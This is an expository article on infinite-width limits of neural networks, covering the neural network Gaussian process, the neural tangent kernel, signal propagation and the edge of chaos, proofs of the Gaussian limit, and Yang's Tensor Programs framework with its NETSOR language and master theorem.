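# Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks: General Theorems and Architecture-by-Architecture Derivations

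## What an infinite-width limit is and the two ways to derive one

The width of a neural network layer is its number of neurons or, for a convolutional layer, its number of channels. An infinite-width limit is what the network's statistics, or the course of its training, tend to as the widths grow without bound. Before training, the weights are random, so the network's output on any given input is random too. In a wide layer, much of this randomness averages out, and what remains often follows a distribution we can write down. The depth, the set of inputs and the number of training steps normally stay fixed as the widths grow. Letting the depth grow too is a separate and usually harder problem.

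Researchers derive these limits in two ways. Some take a single architecture (a particular arrangement of layers and connections) and work out its limit by hand. Others prove a single theorem that covers every network whose computation can be written in a certain formal language. The main examples of this second approach are Yang's *Tensor Programs I* (2019) and its sequels.

### A wide random layer

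Take a layer that receives $n$ numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from the layer before. Neuron $i$ forms a weighted sum of them, its pre-activation,

$$u_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}x_j+b_i ,$$

and passes on $\varphi(u_i)$, where $\varphi$ is a fixed nonlinear function such as tanh. Random initialisation means drawing every weight $w_{ij}$ independently with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, and every bias $b_i$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma_b^2$. For a fixed input the variances of the terms simply add, which gives the expression that Amari, Karakida and Oizumi (2018), in *Statistical Neurodynamics of Deep Networks*, start from:

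$$\mathrm{Var}(u_i)=\sigma_w^2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j^2+\sigma_b^2 .$$

Dividing the weight variance by $n$ makes a limit possible. Suppose every $x_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $\sigma_w=1$ and there is no bias. Each term has a typical size of 0.1 with 100 inputs and 0.01 with 10,000, but the sum has standard deviation 1 either way. If the weight variance were fixed, the pre-activation would grow like $\sqrt n$ and saturate tanh, and if the variance shrank like $1/n^2$, the pre-activation would shrink to zero.

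The sum is also approximately Gaussian. For a fixed input, it is exactly Gaussian at any width if the weights are Gaussian. If each weight is instead a coin flip between $+\sigma_w/\sqrt n$ and $-\sigma_w/\sqrt n$, the sum tends to a Gaussian as the width grows. This follows from the central limit theorem, which applies to sums of many independent terms, each negligible and of finite variance. Each $u_i$ stays random however wide the layer is, but by the law of large numbers, the average of $\varphi(u_i)^2$ over all the neurons converges to a fixed number, which sets the variance in the next layer. Most hand derivations alternate between these two theorems.

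### Neal's network with one hidden layer

Radford Neal found the founding result in the 1990s while asking a question from Bayesian statistics: if one expresses prior beliefs by putting a probability distribution on a network's weights, what does that imply about the function the network computes? Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, goes over the argument again in a few lines. The network has one hidden layer of $n$ neurons and a single output,

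$$f(x)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{n}v_j\,h_j(x),$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the output of hidden neuron $j$ and the output weights $v_j$ have variance $\sigma_w^2/n$.

For a fixed input $x$, the products $v_jh_j(x)$ are independent and identically distributed, because every hidden neuron has its own independent input weights. With a bounded $\varphi$ such as tanh, they also have finite variance, so the central limit theorem makes $f(x)$ Gaussian as $n$ grows, provided the bias $b$ is Gaussian too. For a second input $x'$, the products $v_jh_j(x)$ and $v_jh_j(x')$ may be correlated because they come from the same neuron, but the pairs are independent across neurons. The central limit theorem for vectors therefore makes $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ jointly Gaussian in the same limit, and the same holds for any finite list of inputs. A random function with that property is a Gaussian process. Its mean and its covariance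 function, or kernel, specify it completely.

Here the mean is zero. In the covariance, products of two different neurons' contributions average to zero because the output weights are independent with mean zero. What remains is $n$ identical terms of size $\sigma_w^2/n$ times an expectation, hence

$$K(x,x')=\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x')]=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[h(x)h(x')] .$$

In *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) gave the limiting process its usual name, the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP), and extended the kernel to deep networks by repeating the step at each layer.

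The argument requires both finite variance and independence. Neal also considers output weights with a Cauchy distribution, whose variance is infinite, and shrinks their scale like $1/n$. A limit still exists, but it is not Gaussian, and a few individual hidden neurons keep a visible effect on the function, whereas in the Gaussian limit each neuron's effect is negligible. Williams notes in *Computing with infinite networks* that if the common variance of the output weights is itself random, the hidden neurons' contributions are no longer independent and the central limit theorem no longer applies.

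Williams had a further complaint, that Neal's argument was "an existence proof": it showed that a Gaussian process was there without supplying the kernel needed to use it. For hidden neurons whose $\varphi$ is the error function, an S-shaped curve close to tanh, Williams evaluated the expectation exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}[h(x)h(x')]=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{2\,\tilde x^{\top}\Sigma\tilde x'}{\sqrt{(1+2\tilde x^{\top}\Sigma\tilde x)(1+2\tilde x'^{\top}\Sigma\tilde x')}} ,$$

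where $\tilde x$ is the input with a 1 placed in front for the bias and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the input weights. When all inputs have equal weight variance and $x$ and $x'$ are long vectors, this is close to $1-2\theta/\pi$, with $\theta$ the angle between them. Inputs in the same direction get a value near 1, perpendicular inputs near 0 and opposite inputs near $-1$.

### What a limit is good for

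Once the kernel is known, Bayesian predictions can be computed without a network. Given training inputs with targets $t$ and observation noise of variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$, the mean prediction at a new input $x_*$ is $k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_\epsilon^2 I)^{-1}t$, where $K$ holds the kernel between all pairs of training inputs and $k_*$ holds the kernel between $x_*$ and each training input. This takes only linear algebra, though the computation time grows with the cube of the number of training examples. Williams noted the paradox that infinite networks may be easier to compute with than finite ones. Lee and colleagues tested the deep version on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The best NNGP was often more accurate than fully connected networks trained in the ordinary way, and the trained networks came closer to the NNGP's accuracy as they got wider.

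Another use is predicting whether a deep network will train at all. Signal propagation analysis tracks how the sizes and correlations of activations and gradients change from layer to layer in a wide random network. Amari, Karakida and Oizumi show that each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by a factor that depends on the initial variances. If that factor is 0.9, less than 0.003% of the squared distance remains after 100 layers, and the two inputs become almost indistinguishable. In 2018, Lechao Xiao and colleagues used this kind of analysis to choose an initialisation that let them train a convolutional network of 10,000 layers, which Yang (2019) describes in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* as the analysis's most striking success. They trained it without batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values across a batch of examples,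 and without skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it.

For training itself the central object is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. Write $\theta$ for all the network's parameters. The NTK is the inner product of the parameter gradients at two inputs,

$$\Theta(x,x')=\big\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta),\,\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta)\big\rangle ,$$

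and it measures how far a small gradient step taken on $x'$ moves the output at $x$. Train on $m$ examples with half the mean squared error as the loss and infinitesimally small steps, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Theta(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

This equation is of limited use at finite width because $\Theta$ changes as the parameters move. Jacot and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions and for a fixed training time, this change vanishes as the width grows, which makes the equation linear and solvable. The linear equation also gives a bound on the learning rate. With steps of size $\eta$, each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector of $\Theta$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda/m$, so training diverges if $\eta$ exceeds $2m/\lambda_{\max}$. Other wide limits, in which the hidden layers do change during training, yield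 rules for scaling learning rates with width. The best known is the maximal update parametrization (μP).

The limit is of little practical interest if real networks are far from it. Williams expected the gap to shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ and found in a small experiment that a finite network usually needed hundreds of hidden neurons to predict as well as the Gaussian process, though sometimes ten were enough. Yang measured the gap for four architectures, using 100 random networks at each width from 32 to 8,192, and found that the relative error of the kernel fell at the rate Williams expected. Quadrupling the width therefore only halves the error, but the error is already small at widths in the thousands. Yang measured networks at initialisation, so these results do not show how close a trained network stays to its limit.

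### From random nets to a dispute about method

The study of large random networks is older than Neal's result. L. I. Rozonoer in 1969 and Shun-ichi Amari from 1970 onwards asked which behaviours nearly all large random networks share, a subject Amari named statistical neurodynamics. In *Mathematical Neuroscience*, Amari describes the basic model, in which neurons output $+1$ or $-1$ and feed back into one another at each time step. Amari derived an equation for the average output and another for the fraction $D$ of neurons in which two states differ. In the simplest case, one step turns $D$ into $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt D$, so a difference in 1% of the neurons becomes a difference in about 6.4%. The derivation is sound for one step, but at the second step the state depends on the weights that multiply it, so the independence needed for the central limit theorem no longer holds. Simulations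 nevertheless agreed with the equations, and decades later Amari still called their theoretical justification "an unsolved problem". Neal and Williams came to random networks separately in the 1990s, through Bayesian statistics. In 2016 two groups, led by Ben Poole and Samuel Schoenholz, applied Amari's kind of analysis to deep networks, and Lee and colleagues then pointed out that researchers in both traditions had derived the same recursion for the covariance.

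By 2019 researchers had derived the NNGP by hand for fully connected networks and simple convolutional ones. Yang thought this was too slow, because new architectures kept appearing and if each needed its own paper, "theory will never catch up to practice". The standard argument also assumes that each layer has its own independent weights, so it fails, as Amari's had, when a network uses the same matrix twice. One can fix this case by case, but Yang chose to write computations as tensor programs, which are lists of permitted steps such as matrix multiplications and coordinatewise functions, and to prove a master theorem that gives the infinite-width limit of any such program. The results for recurrent networks, batch normalisation and attention are corollaries of this theorem.

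Researchers who work on one architecture answer that a treatment broad enough for everything may lose the particular structure they want to understand. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, make this argument for attention, the mechanism by which a transformer compares the positions in a sequence and sets how much each draws on the others. Yang's Gaussian limit for attention requires dividing the similarity scores by $n$, where practitioners divide by $\sqrt n$. Under Yang's scaling every score tends to zero, so the limiting layer no longer compares positions. People who study signal propagation stay with particular cases for a different reason. They mostly want to know what happens as the depth grows, and Yang acknowledges that the general theorems hold only for a fixed number of steps and do not justify then taking the depth to infinity.

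Some researchers have worked on both approaches, so the field does not divide neatly into two camps. Yang co-wrote signal propagation papers on residual networks (those with skip connections) in 2017 and on batch-normalised networks in 2018, before the general theorems appeared. Sakai and colleagues build their attention result on the tensor-programs framework, and one of them, Ryo Karakida, had worked with Amari on statistical neurodynamics. The disagreement is more about what counts as an answer, and it mixes up three questions: whether a limit exists, whether anyone can compute it, and whether it explains anything about the architecture.

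Proving that a limit exists, calculating it, and using it to explain an architecture are separate tasks, and work on a limit often achieves some without the others. Neal's Cauchy networks have a well-defined limit, but Neal knows of no feasible way to make predictions from it directly. Amari had equations that anyone could evaluate and that matched simulations, but no proof that the limit they described was the right one. Attention with scores divided by $n$ has a limit that can be calculated, but that limit explains nothing about the comparison between positions that attention was designed to make. Yang's argument about pace is strongest on existence, where one proof can replace dozens. It is weaker on explanation, because somebody still has to work out what a kernel from a general theorem implies for a particular architecture.

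## Fully connected networks, derived by hand

In a fully connected network, each neuron receives the outputs of every neuron in the previous layer. Neal's argument covers networks with one hidden layer. Extending it to many layers requires working out how the distribution of one layer's pre-activations depends on that of the previous layer.

### The recursion for variance and correlation

Write $u_i^{\ell}(x)$ for the pre-activation of neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$ when the input is $x$:

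$$u_i^{\ell}(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}W_{ij}^{\ell}\,\varphi\big(u_j^{\ell-1}(x)\big)+b_i^{\ell},$$

with Gaussian weights of variance $\sigma_w^2/n$ and Gaussian biases of variance $\sigma_b^2$. Now hold layer $\ell-1$ fixed. The matrix $W^{\ell}$ played no part in producing that layer, so its entries are still independent Gaussian numbers, and each pre-activation in layer $\ell$ is a fixed linear combination of them plus a bias. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the pair $u_i^{\ell}(x),u_i^{\ell}(x')$ is therefore jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

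$$S^{\ell}(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\varphi\big(u_j^{\ell-1}(x)\big)\,\varphi\big(u_j^{\ell-1}(x')\big).$$

Pairs belonging to different neurons are independent, because they use different rows of $W^{\ell}$.

The limit comes in only at the next step. $S^{\ell}$ is random, since it depends on the layer below, but it is an average over $n$ neurons. If those neurons are independent, or close to it, the law of large numbers makes $S^{\ell}$ converge to a fixed number:

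$$K^{\ell}(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(U)\,\varphi(U')\big],$$

where $U$ and $U'$ are Gaussian with the variances and covariance that $K^{\ell-1}$ gives for $x$ and $x'$. The recursion starts from $K^1(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,x\cdot x'/d$ for inputs with $d$ coordinates. The derivation thus uses independence in two places. Independence between $W^{\ell}$ and everything below it makes the pre-activations Gaussian, and independence between the neurons of a layer gives the average a fixed limit.

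For a single input the recursion tracks only the variance $q^{\ell}=K^{\ell}(x,x)$, which is also the mean squared pre-activation across a wide layer:

$$q^{\ell}=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\varphi\big(\sqrt{q^{\ell-1}}\,Z\big)^2\Big],\qquad Z\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

For two inputs with the same variance, the correlation is $c^{\ell}=K^{\ell}(x,x')/q^{\ell}$. The expectation has a closed form for some functions $\varphi$. For the rest, Lee and colleagues compute it numerically once, on a grid of variances and correlations, and then look up the values for every layer and every pair of inputs.

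### A ReLU network worked through

ReLU, $\varphi(u)=\max(u,0)$, is one of the functions with a closed form. Take $\sigma_w^2=2$, so that the weight variance is $2/n$, and no biases. ReLU sets half of a symmetric distribution to zero, which halves the mean square, and the factor 2 restores it. The variance therefore stays the same from layer to layer. Kaiming He and colleagues recommended this initialisation in 2015 for that reason. The correlation follows

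$$c^{\ell}=\frac1\pi\Big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\Big),\qquad \theta=\arccos c^{\ell-1}.$$

Two orthogonal inputs of equal length give first-layer pre-activations with correlation 0. In the second layer $\theta=\pi/2$, so the correlation is $1/\pi\approx0.318$. Putting $\theta=\arccos 0.318\approx1.247$ back into the formula gives 0.494 for the third layer, and so on:

| Layer | Correlation | Angle |
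|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90° |
| 2 | 0.318 | 71° |
| 3 | 0.494 | 60° |
| 4 | 0.605 | 53° |
| 5 | 0.681 | 47° |

The value $1/\pi$ is easy to check without the formula. Uncorrelated Gaussian variables are independent, so $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(U)\varphi(U')]$ is the square of $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(U)]=\sqrt{q/2\pi}$, and doubling it gives $q/\pi$. The correlation appears because ReLU outputs are never negative, so even two unrelated output vectors both have a positive average and therefore a positive inner product.

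The correlation between inputs keeps rising with depth, but more and more slowly. In *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) show that $1-c^{\ell}$ eventually falls like $9\pi^2/(2\ell^2)$. After 100 layers, two inputs that started perpendicular therefore have a correlation of about 0.996, and the network has lost most of what distinguished them.

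### Order, chaos and the line between them

*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) studies how this loss depends on the two initial variances, mainly for tanh networks. In tanh networks, the variance settles at a fixed value $q^*$, often within four layers, whatever the size of the input. Correlations take about 20 layers to settle, so one can set the variance to $q^*$ and study the correlation alone.

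A correlation of 1 always maps to 1, since identical inputs stay identical. What matters is whether two nearly identical inputs move together or apart. Suppose their pre-activations at neuron $j$ differ by a small amount $\delta_j$. After the nonlinearity the difference is roughly $\varphi'(u_j)\,\delta_j$, and the next weight matrix turns these differences into new ones with mean square $\sigma_w^2\frac1n\sum_j\varphi'(u_j)^2\delta_j^2$. In a wide network the $\delta_j$ are nearly independent of the $u_j$, so each layer multiplies the mean squared difference by

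$$\chi=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\varphi'\big(\sqrt{q^*}\,Z\big)^2\Big].$$

This is the factor in Amari, Karakida and Oizumi's analysis of nearby inputs, evaluated at the settled variance. It is also the slope of the map from $c^{\ell-1}$ to $c^{\ell}$ at $c=1$.

If $\chi<1$, nearby inputs converge, and Poole and colleagues call the network ordered. With tanh, even inputs that start far apart end up with correlation 1, because every input receives the same biases, which come to dominate. If $\chi>1$, the network is chaotic. Nearby inputs separate until their correlation reaches some $c^*$ below 1, and $c^*$ decreases as the weight variance increases. The boundary $\chi=1$ is the edge of chaos. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2025) gives its location for tanh with $\sigma_b=0.3$ as $\sigma_w\approx1.396$.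 Poole and colleagues simulated individual networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, and the variances and correlations closely matched the predictions. When they fed a circle of inputs into a chaotic network, the circle's image grew more tangled with each layer, and its total curvature grew exponentially with depth.

ReLU fits this picture only partly. Its slope is 1 for half of all pre-activations and 0 for the other half, so $\chi=\sigma_w^2/2$ at any variance. The edge of chaos is a single point, $\sigma_w^2=2$ with no biases, which is the setting used in the table. When $\sigma_w^2>2$, the variance grows without limit but correlations still tend to 1, so ReLU has no chaotic phase like that of tanh.

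The choice of $\varphi$ also affects how much of the difference between two inputs survives on the edge of chaos. Hayou and colleagues prove that $1-c^{\ell}$ falls only like $1/\ell$ for smooth functions such as tanh. With the constant that Tamai and colleagues compute for $\sigma_b=0.3$, $1-c^{\ell}$ is about 0.04 after 100 layers, roughly ten times its value for ReLU.

### Depth scales and what trained on MNIST

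Away from the edge the approach to the final correlation is exponential. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, wrote it as $|c^{\ell}-c^*|\sim e^{-\ell/\xi_c}$ and called $\xi_c$ a depth scale, the number of layers over which the remaining difference shrinks by a factor $e$. Linearising the correlation map around $c^*$ gives

$$\frac{1}{\xi_c}=-\log\Big(\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi'(U)\,\varphi'(U')\big]\Big),$$

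where $U$ and $U'$ have variance $q^*$ and correlation $c^*$. In the ordered phase $c^*=1$ and the right-hand side is simply $-\log\chi$. At $\chi=0.9$ the depth scale is 9.5 layers and at $\chi=0.98$ it is about 50. It diverges as $\chi$ approaches 1 from either side. A similar scale $\xi_q$ governs the variance of a single input, but for tanh it is much shorter and stays finite at the edge.

Schoenholz and colleagues proposed that a network can train only if some information about its inputs reaches the output, so its depth $L$ cannot be much larger than $\xi_c$. To test this, they trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with $\sigma_b^2=0.05$ and $\sigma_w^2$ between 1 and 4. They plotted training accuracy against depth and weight variance and overlaid multiples of $\xi_c$. Networks trained when $L$ was below about $6\xi_c$. By that rule, a network with $\chi=0.9$ can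 have about 57 layers, and an ordered network can reach 300 layers only if $\chi$ is about 0.98 or higher.

The theory predicted the shape of the boundary, including its peak at the edge of chaos, but not the factor of 6, which Schoenholz and colleagues read off the plots and could not explain. At $6\xi_c$ only about 0.25% of the initial deviation from $c^*$ remains, so training evidently needs very little signal. The same rule held for both data sets, short and long training runs, and two optimisers, which is good evidence that the limit comes from the initialisation.

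Deep networks in the ordered phase also have vanishing gradients, so the MNIST boundary alone could not show which of the two problems stops training. Dropout, which switches off a random subset of neurons at each training step, helped to separate them. Under dropout, two copies of the same input lose different neurons, so a correlation of 1 is no longer a fixed point. This makes $\xi_c$ finite for every choice of variances, although the size of the gradients can still be stable. Switching off just 1% of neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and $\xi_c$ again predicted the boundary.

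Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in NNGP classifiers, which do not use gradient descent. The classifiers were most accurate near the edge of chaos, and accuracy fell more sharply on either side as the kernel got deeper. A deep kernel takes almost the same value for every pair of distinct inputs, and at sufficient depth the differences are too small for floating-point arithmetic to represent.

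The results above concern whether a network can fit its training data. Tamai and colleagues conclude that a deep network generalises well only if it is at the edge and its depth suits the particular point chosen on the edge.

The position of the edge of chaos is also an infinite-width result. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) treats the logarithm of the distance between two inputs as a random walk through the layers. If each layer multiplied the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance, the average over many networks would stay constant, but in a typical network it would fall by 1% every two layers. Keeping the typical distance constant requires a larger weight variance than the infinite-width theory gives, by about $8/n$ at width $n$ for tanh with $\sigma_b^2=0.05$. This shift is negligible at width 1,000, where it is 0.008, but simulations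 at width 64 measured a shift of 0.14. Earlier calculations found no shift because they averaged over networks, and a few networks in which the distance grows dominate that average. At width 64 on MNIST, Caesar's corrected initialisation beat the standard ones at their usual settings, slightly in shallow networks and by a large margin in deep ones.

### What the proofs added

Schoenholz and colleagues took the Gaussian approximation "as given". Poole and colleagues justified it by the independence of the weights from the activity in earlier layers. This independence is enough for the first half of the derivation, where the layer below is fixed, but it does not justify the law of large numbers. At finite width the neurons of the second layer are not independent, because they all depend on the same first layer. If the first-layer activations are large, every second-layer neuron has a larger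 variance. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, points out that Neal's thesis makes this mistake. It infers that two outputs are independent because the weights leading into them are, although at finite width the outputs are only uncorrelated.

*Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) describes the same gap in terms of the recursion. The recursion shows that a layer tends to a Gaussian if the layer below is exactly Gaussian, but at finite width the layer below is only approximately Gaussian. How fast that layer becomes Gaussian could in principle affect the layers above.

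Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by sending the widths to infinity one at a time, first $n_1$ with the other widths fixed, then $n_2$, and so on up the network. By the time a layer's width goes to infinity, the layer below it is already an exact Gaussian process with independent neurons. However, this limit describes networks in which each layer is vastly wider than the next, unlike real networks. Taking the limits in a different order may give a different result. For example, an error of size $n_2/n_1$ would vanish if $n_1$ grew first, but would remain 1 if the two widths stayed equal as they grew.

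In an appendix, Lee and colleagues also sketch an argument for Gaussian weights that does not depend on the order in which the layer widths go to infinity. Given $S^{\ell-1}$, the distribution of $S^{\ell}$ does not depend on earlier layers, so for a fixed set of inputs the network reduces to a Markov chain of small random matrices. The randomness added at each step has variance of order $1/n$ and vanishes as $n \to \infty$.

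Matthews and colleagues proved the result for widths that grow together, even at quite different rates. Their proof relies on exchangeability: relabelling the neurons of a layer does not change their joint distribution, and a central limit theorem exists for exchangeable variables that are not independent. Hanin's later proof stays closer to the physicists' argument and supplies the missing law of large numbers. For any reasonable function $f$ of the pre-activations in a layer of width $n$,

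$$\mathrm{Var}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(u_i)\Big]=\frac1n\,\mathrm{Var}[f(u_1)]+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\mathrm{Cov}\big[f(u_1),f(u_2)\big].$$

Both terms vanish as $n$ grows. The first does so directly. For the second, two neurons are independent once the layer below is fixed, so they can covary only through the randomness of $S$. Since $S$ is an average over the layer below, its fluctuations vanish by the same argument applied one layer down. The induction starts at the first layer, whose neurons are independent without any conditioning.

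| Proof | How the widths grow | Weights | Nonlinearity | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, main argument | One after another | Any that satisfy the central limit theorem | Any that satisfies the central limit theorem | Finite sets |
| Matthews and colleagues | Together, at any rates | Gaussian | Continuous, at most linear growth | Countable sets |
| Hanin | Together | Any with mean zero, the right variance and finite higher moments | Derivative with at most polynomial growth | Whole functions on a closed, bounded region |

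Hanin handles non-Gaussian weights by replacing them with Gaussian ones, one at a time, and bounding the total change. The biases must be Gaussian, because each neuron has only one bias and its distribution does not average out. The shape of the first layer's weight distribution does not average out either, because the number of inputs stays fixed, so it affects the kernel.

The last column of the table matters less in practice because predictions on a data set involve finitely many inputs, and any of the three results covers that case. A statement about the network's maximum output over an interval involves uncountably many inputs and needs convergence of whole functions. *Large-width functional asymptotics for deep Gaussian neural networks* (2021) proves such convergence in the setting of Matthews and colleagues.

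These proofs confirmed the physicists' recursion without changing the kernel, and established when one can rely on it. They did not establish how wide a network must be for the limit to be a good approximation on a given task. Matthews and colleagues compared Bayesian networks having three hidden layers of 50 neurons with the corresponding Gaussian process on six small data sets. The two agreed closely on five, but the finite network predicted clearly better on the sixth, a data set on yacht-hull drag.

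### Where a reused matrix breaks the argument

All these derivations hold the layer below fixed and treat the next weight matrix as fresh. Yang identifies this as the step that fails when layers share a matrix. Suppose the second and third layers both use $W$, with no biases, and write $a=\varphi(u^1)$ and $a'=\varphi(u^2)$ for the activations of the first and second layers. To analyse the third layer one fixes $u^1$ and $u^2$. But $u^2=Wa$, so fixing them imposes a linear equation on each row of $W$, and the entries of a row are no longer independent with mean zero. The third layer computes $u^3=Wa'$, and the part of $a'$ that points along $a$ meets weights whose effect is already known. Given the first two layers, neuron $i$ now has the mean

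$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i^3\,\big|\,u^1,u^2\big]=\frac{a\cdot a'}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,u_i^2 ,$$

where the derivation for separate matrices has zero. If $a$ and $a'$ have equal length and an angle of 60° between them, the expected value of each third-layer pre-activation is half the second-layer one, and its conditional variance is three quarters of $S^3$. Only the part of $a'$ perpendicular to $a$ still meets fresh random weights.

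## Tensor programs and the theorem that covers many architectures

The calculation for a reused matrix shows why the layer-by-layer argument fails and how to repair it. If we hold the earlier layers fixed, the next product with $W$ is a known multiple of an earlier product plus fresh Gaussian noise, and we can track both parts. This step does not depend on what the network computed between the two uses of $W$. Yang built a general theorem on it in the first *Tensor Programs* paper and designed a small formal language, NETSOR, to define precisely which computations the theorem covers.

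### The NETSOR language

A NETSOR program is a list of assignments that runs once from top to bottom. It starts from random matrices and random vectors. Each $n\times n$ matrix $W$ has independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and variance $\sigma_W^2/n$. Each starting vector has $n$ independent Gaussian coordinates, though two starting vectors may be correlated with each other coordinate by coordinate. Three rules create new vectors:

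- MatMul multiplies a vector by a matrix: $g=Wh$.
- LinComb adds vectors with constant coefficients: $g=c_1g^1+\dots+c_kg^k$.
- Nonlin applies a function of $k$ variables to $k$ vectors, one coordinate at a time: $h_\alpha=\varphi(g^1_\alpha,\dots,g^k_\alpha)$.

Every variable has a type. Matrices have type A. Vectors that become Gaussian as $n$ grows have type G, and these include all results of MatMul and LinComb. Results of Nonlin have type H and are usually not Gaussian. In a neural network, the pre-activations are G-variables and the activations are H-variables. The program's outputs are numbers of the form $v\cdot h/\sqrt n$, where $v$ is a starting vector used nowhere else in the program.

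The program starts from $W^1x$ rather than from the network's input $x$, because a program's vectors have $n$ random coordinates. $W^1x$ is a Gaussian vector of length $n$, while an input such as an image is not random and has a fixed number of pixels.

Yang's first example is a ReLU network with two hidden layers. Suppose that the coordinates of $W^1x$, the biases and $v$ all have variance 1, and that $W^2$ has entries of variance $1/n$. The whole program, with the mean square of a typical coordinate in the limit, is:

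| Line | Rule | Mean square |
|---|---|---|
| $W^1x,\ b^1,\ b^2,\ v$ | starting vectors | 1 each |
| $u^1=W^1x+b^1$ | LinComb | 2 |
| $a^1=\mathrm{ReLU}(u^1)$ | Nonlin | 1 |
| $g^2=W^2a^1$ | MatMul | 1 |
| $u^2=g^2+b^2$ | LinComb | 2 |
| $a^2=\mathrm{ReLU}(u^2)$ | Nonlin | 1 |
| $v\cdot a^2/\sqrt n$ | output | 1 |

Other architectures need more lines but no new rules. A convolutional layer has a separate matrix for each position in its filter, and the program multiplies the activations at every pixel by the same set of matrices. A skip connection is a Nonlin line that adds a layer's input to its output. Batch normalisation on a batch of $B$ examples is a function of the $B$ values that one neuron takes across the batch. A loop is shorthand for the lines written out, so the numbers of layers, pixels, time steps and examples must stay fixed as $n$ grows.

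To find the covariance between a network's outputs on two inputs, one writes a program that runs the network on each input with the same matrices. Even an ordinary fully connected network therefore reuses every matrix when there is more than one input. The general theorem treats this reuse the same way as the reuse of a matrix in two different layers.

### Limit variables

For each vector $g$ in a program, Yang defines a scalar random variable $Z^g$, the limit variable, which describes a typical coordinate of $g$ when $n$ is large. The limit variables of the starting vectors are Gaussians with the specified covariances. LinComb and Nonlin carry over directly:

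$$Z^{c_1g^1+\dots+c_kg^k}=c_1Z^{g^1}+\dots+c_kZ^{g^k},\qquad Z^{\varphi(g^1,\dots,g^k)}=\varphi(Z^{g^1},\dots,Z^{g^k}).$$

Under MatMul, $Z^{Wh}$ is a Gaussian with mean zero. It is independent of the starting vectors' limit variables and of products with any other matrix. Two products with the same matrix have covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(Z^{Wh},Z^{Wh'}\big)=\sigma_W^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[Z^hZ^{h'}\big].$$

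The right-hand side involves only vectors from earlier lines, so one can work through the program in order.

In the limit, different coordinates of a vector behave like independent draws. The same coordinate of two vectors may be correlated, and the limit variables capture that correlation. In the network that uses $W$ in both its second and third layers, with $u^2=Wa$, $a'=\varphi(u^2)$ and $u^3=Wa'$, the MatMul rule gives $Z^{u^2}$ and $Z^{u^3}$ covariance $\sigma_W^2\,\mathbb{E}[Z^aZ^{a'}]$. This leads to the same conditional mean as before, with expectations in place of inner products. For ReLU with $\sigma_W^2=2$ and first-layer variance 1, the covariance is $1/\pi\approx0.318$, whereas it would be zero with two separate matrices. The variance of $u^3$ is 1 in both cases, so the reuse can be detected only by comparing layers.

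### The master theorem

The master theorem connects these symbolic rules to actual networks. Let $g^1,\dots,g^M$ be all the G-variables of a NETSOR program. Suppose that the matrices and starting vectors are Gaussian as described, that the number of lines is fixed, and that every function in the program is controlled, meaning that

$$|\varphi(z)|\le e^{C\lVert z\rVert^{2-\varepsilon}+c}$$

for some positive constants $C$, $c$ and $\varepsilon$. Then for every controlled function $\psi$, with probability 1,

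$$\frac1n\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n}\psi\big(g^1_\alpha,\dots,g^M_\alpha\big)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}\,\psi\big(Z^{g^1},\dots,Z^{g^M}\big)\qquad\text{as }n\to\infty .$$

The growth condition keeps the expectations finite. A Gaussian density falls like $e^{-z^2/2q}$, where $q$ is the variance, so a controlled function always has a finite mean and mean square. The function $e^{z^2}$ is not controlled, and its mean is infinite once the variance reaches 1/2. The theorem does not require functions to be smooth or even continuous, so it covers step functions, which the proof by Matthews and colleagues does not.

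The Gaussian process limit then follows as it did for fully connected networks. For fixed vectors $h^1,\dots,h^k$, the outputs $v\cdot h^i/\sqrt n$ are Gaussian with covariances $\sigma_v^2\,h^i\cdot h^j/n$, where $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of the coordinates of $v$. By the master theorem these covariances converge to

$$K_{ij}=\sigma_v^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[Z^{h^i}Z^{h^j}\big].$$

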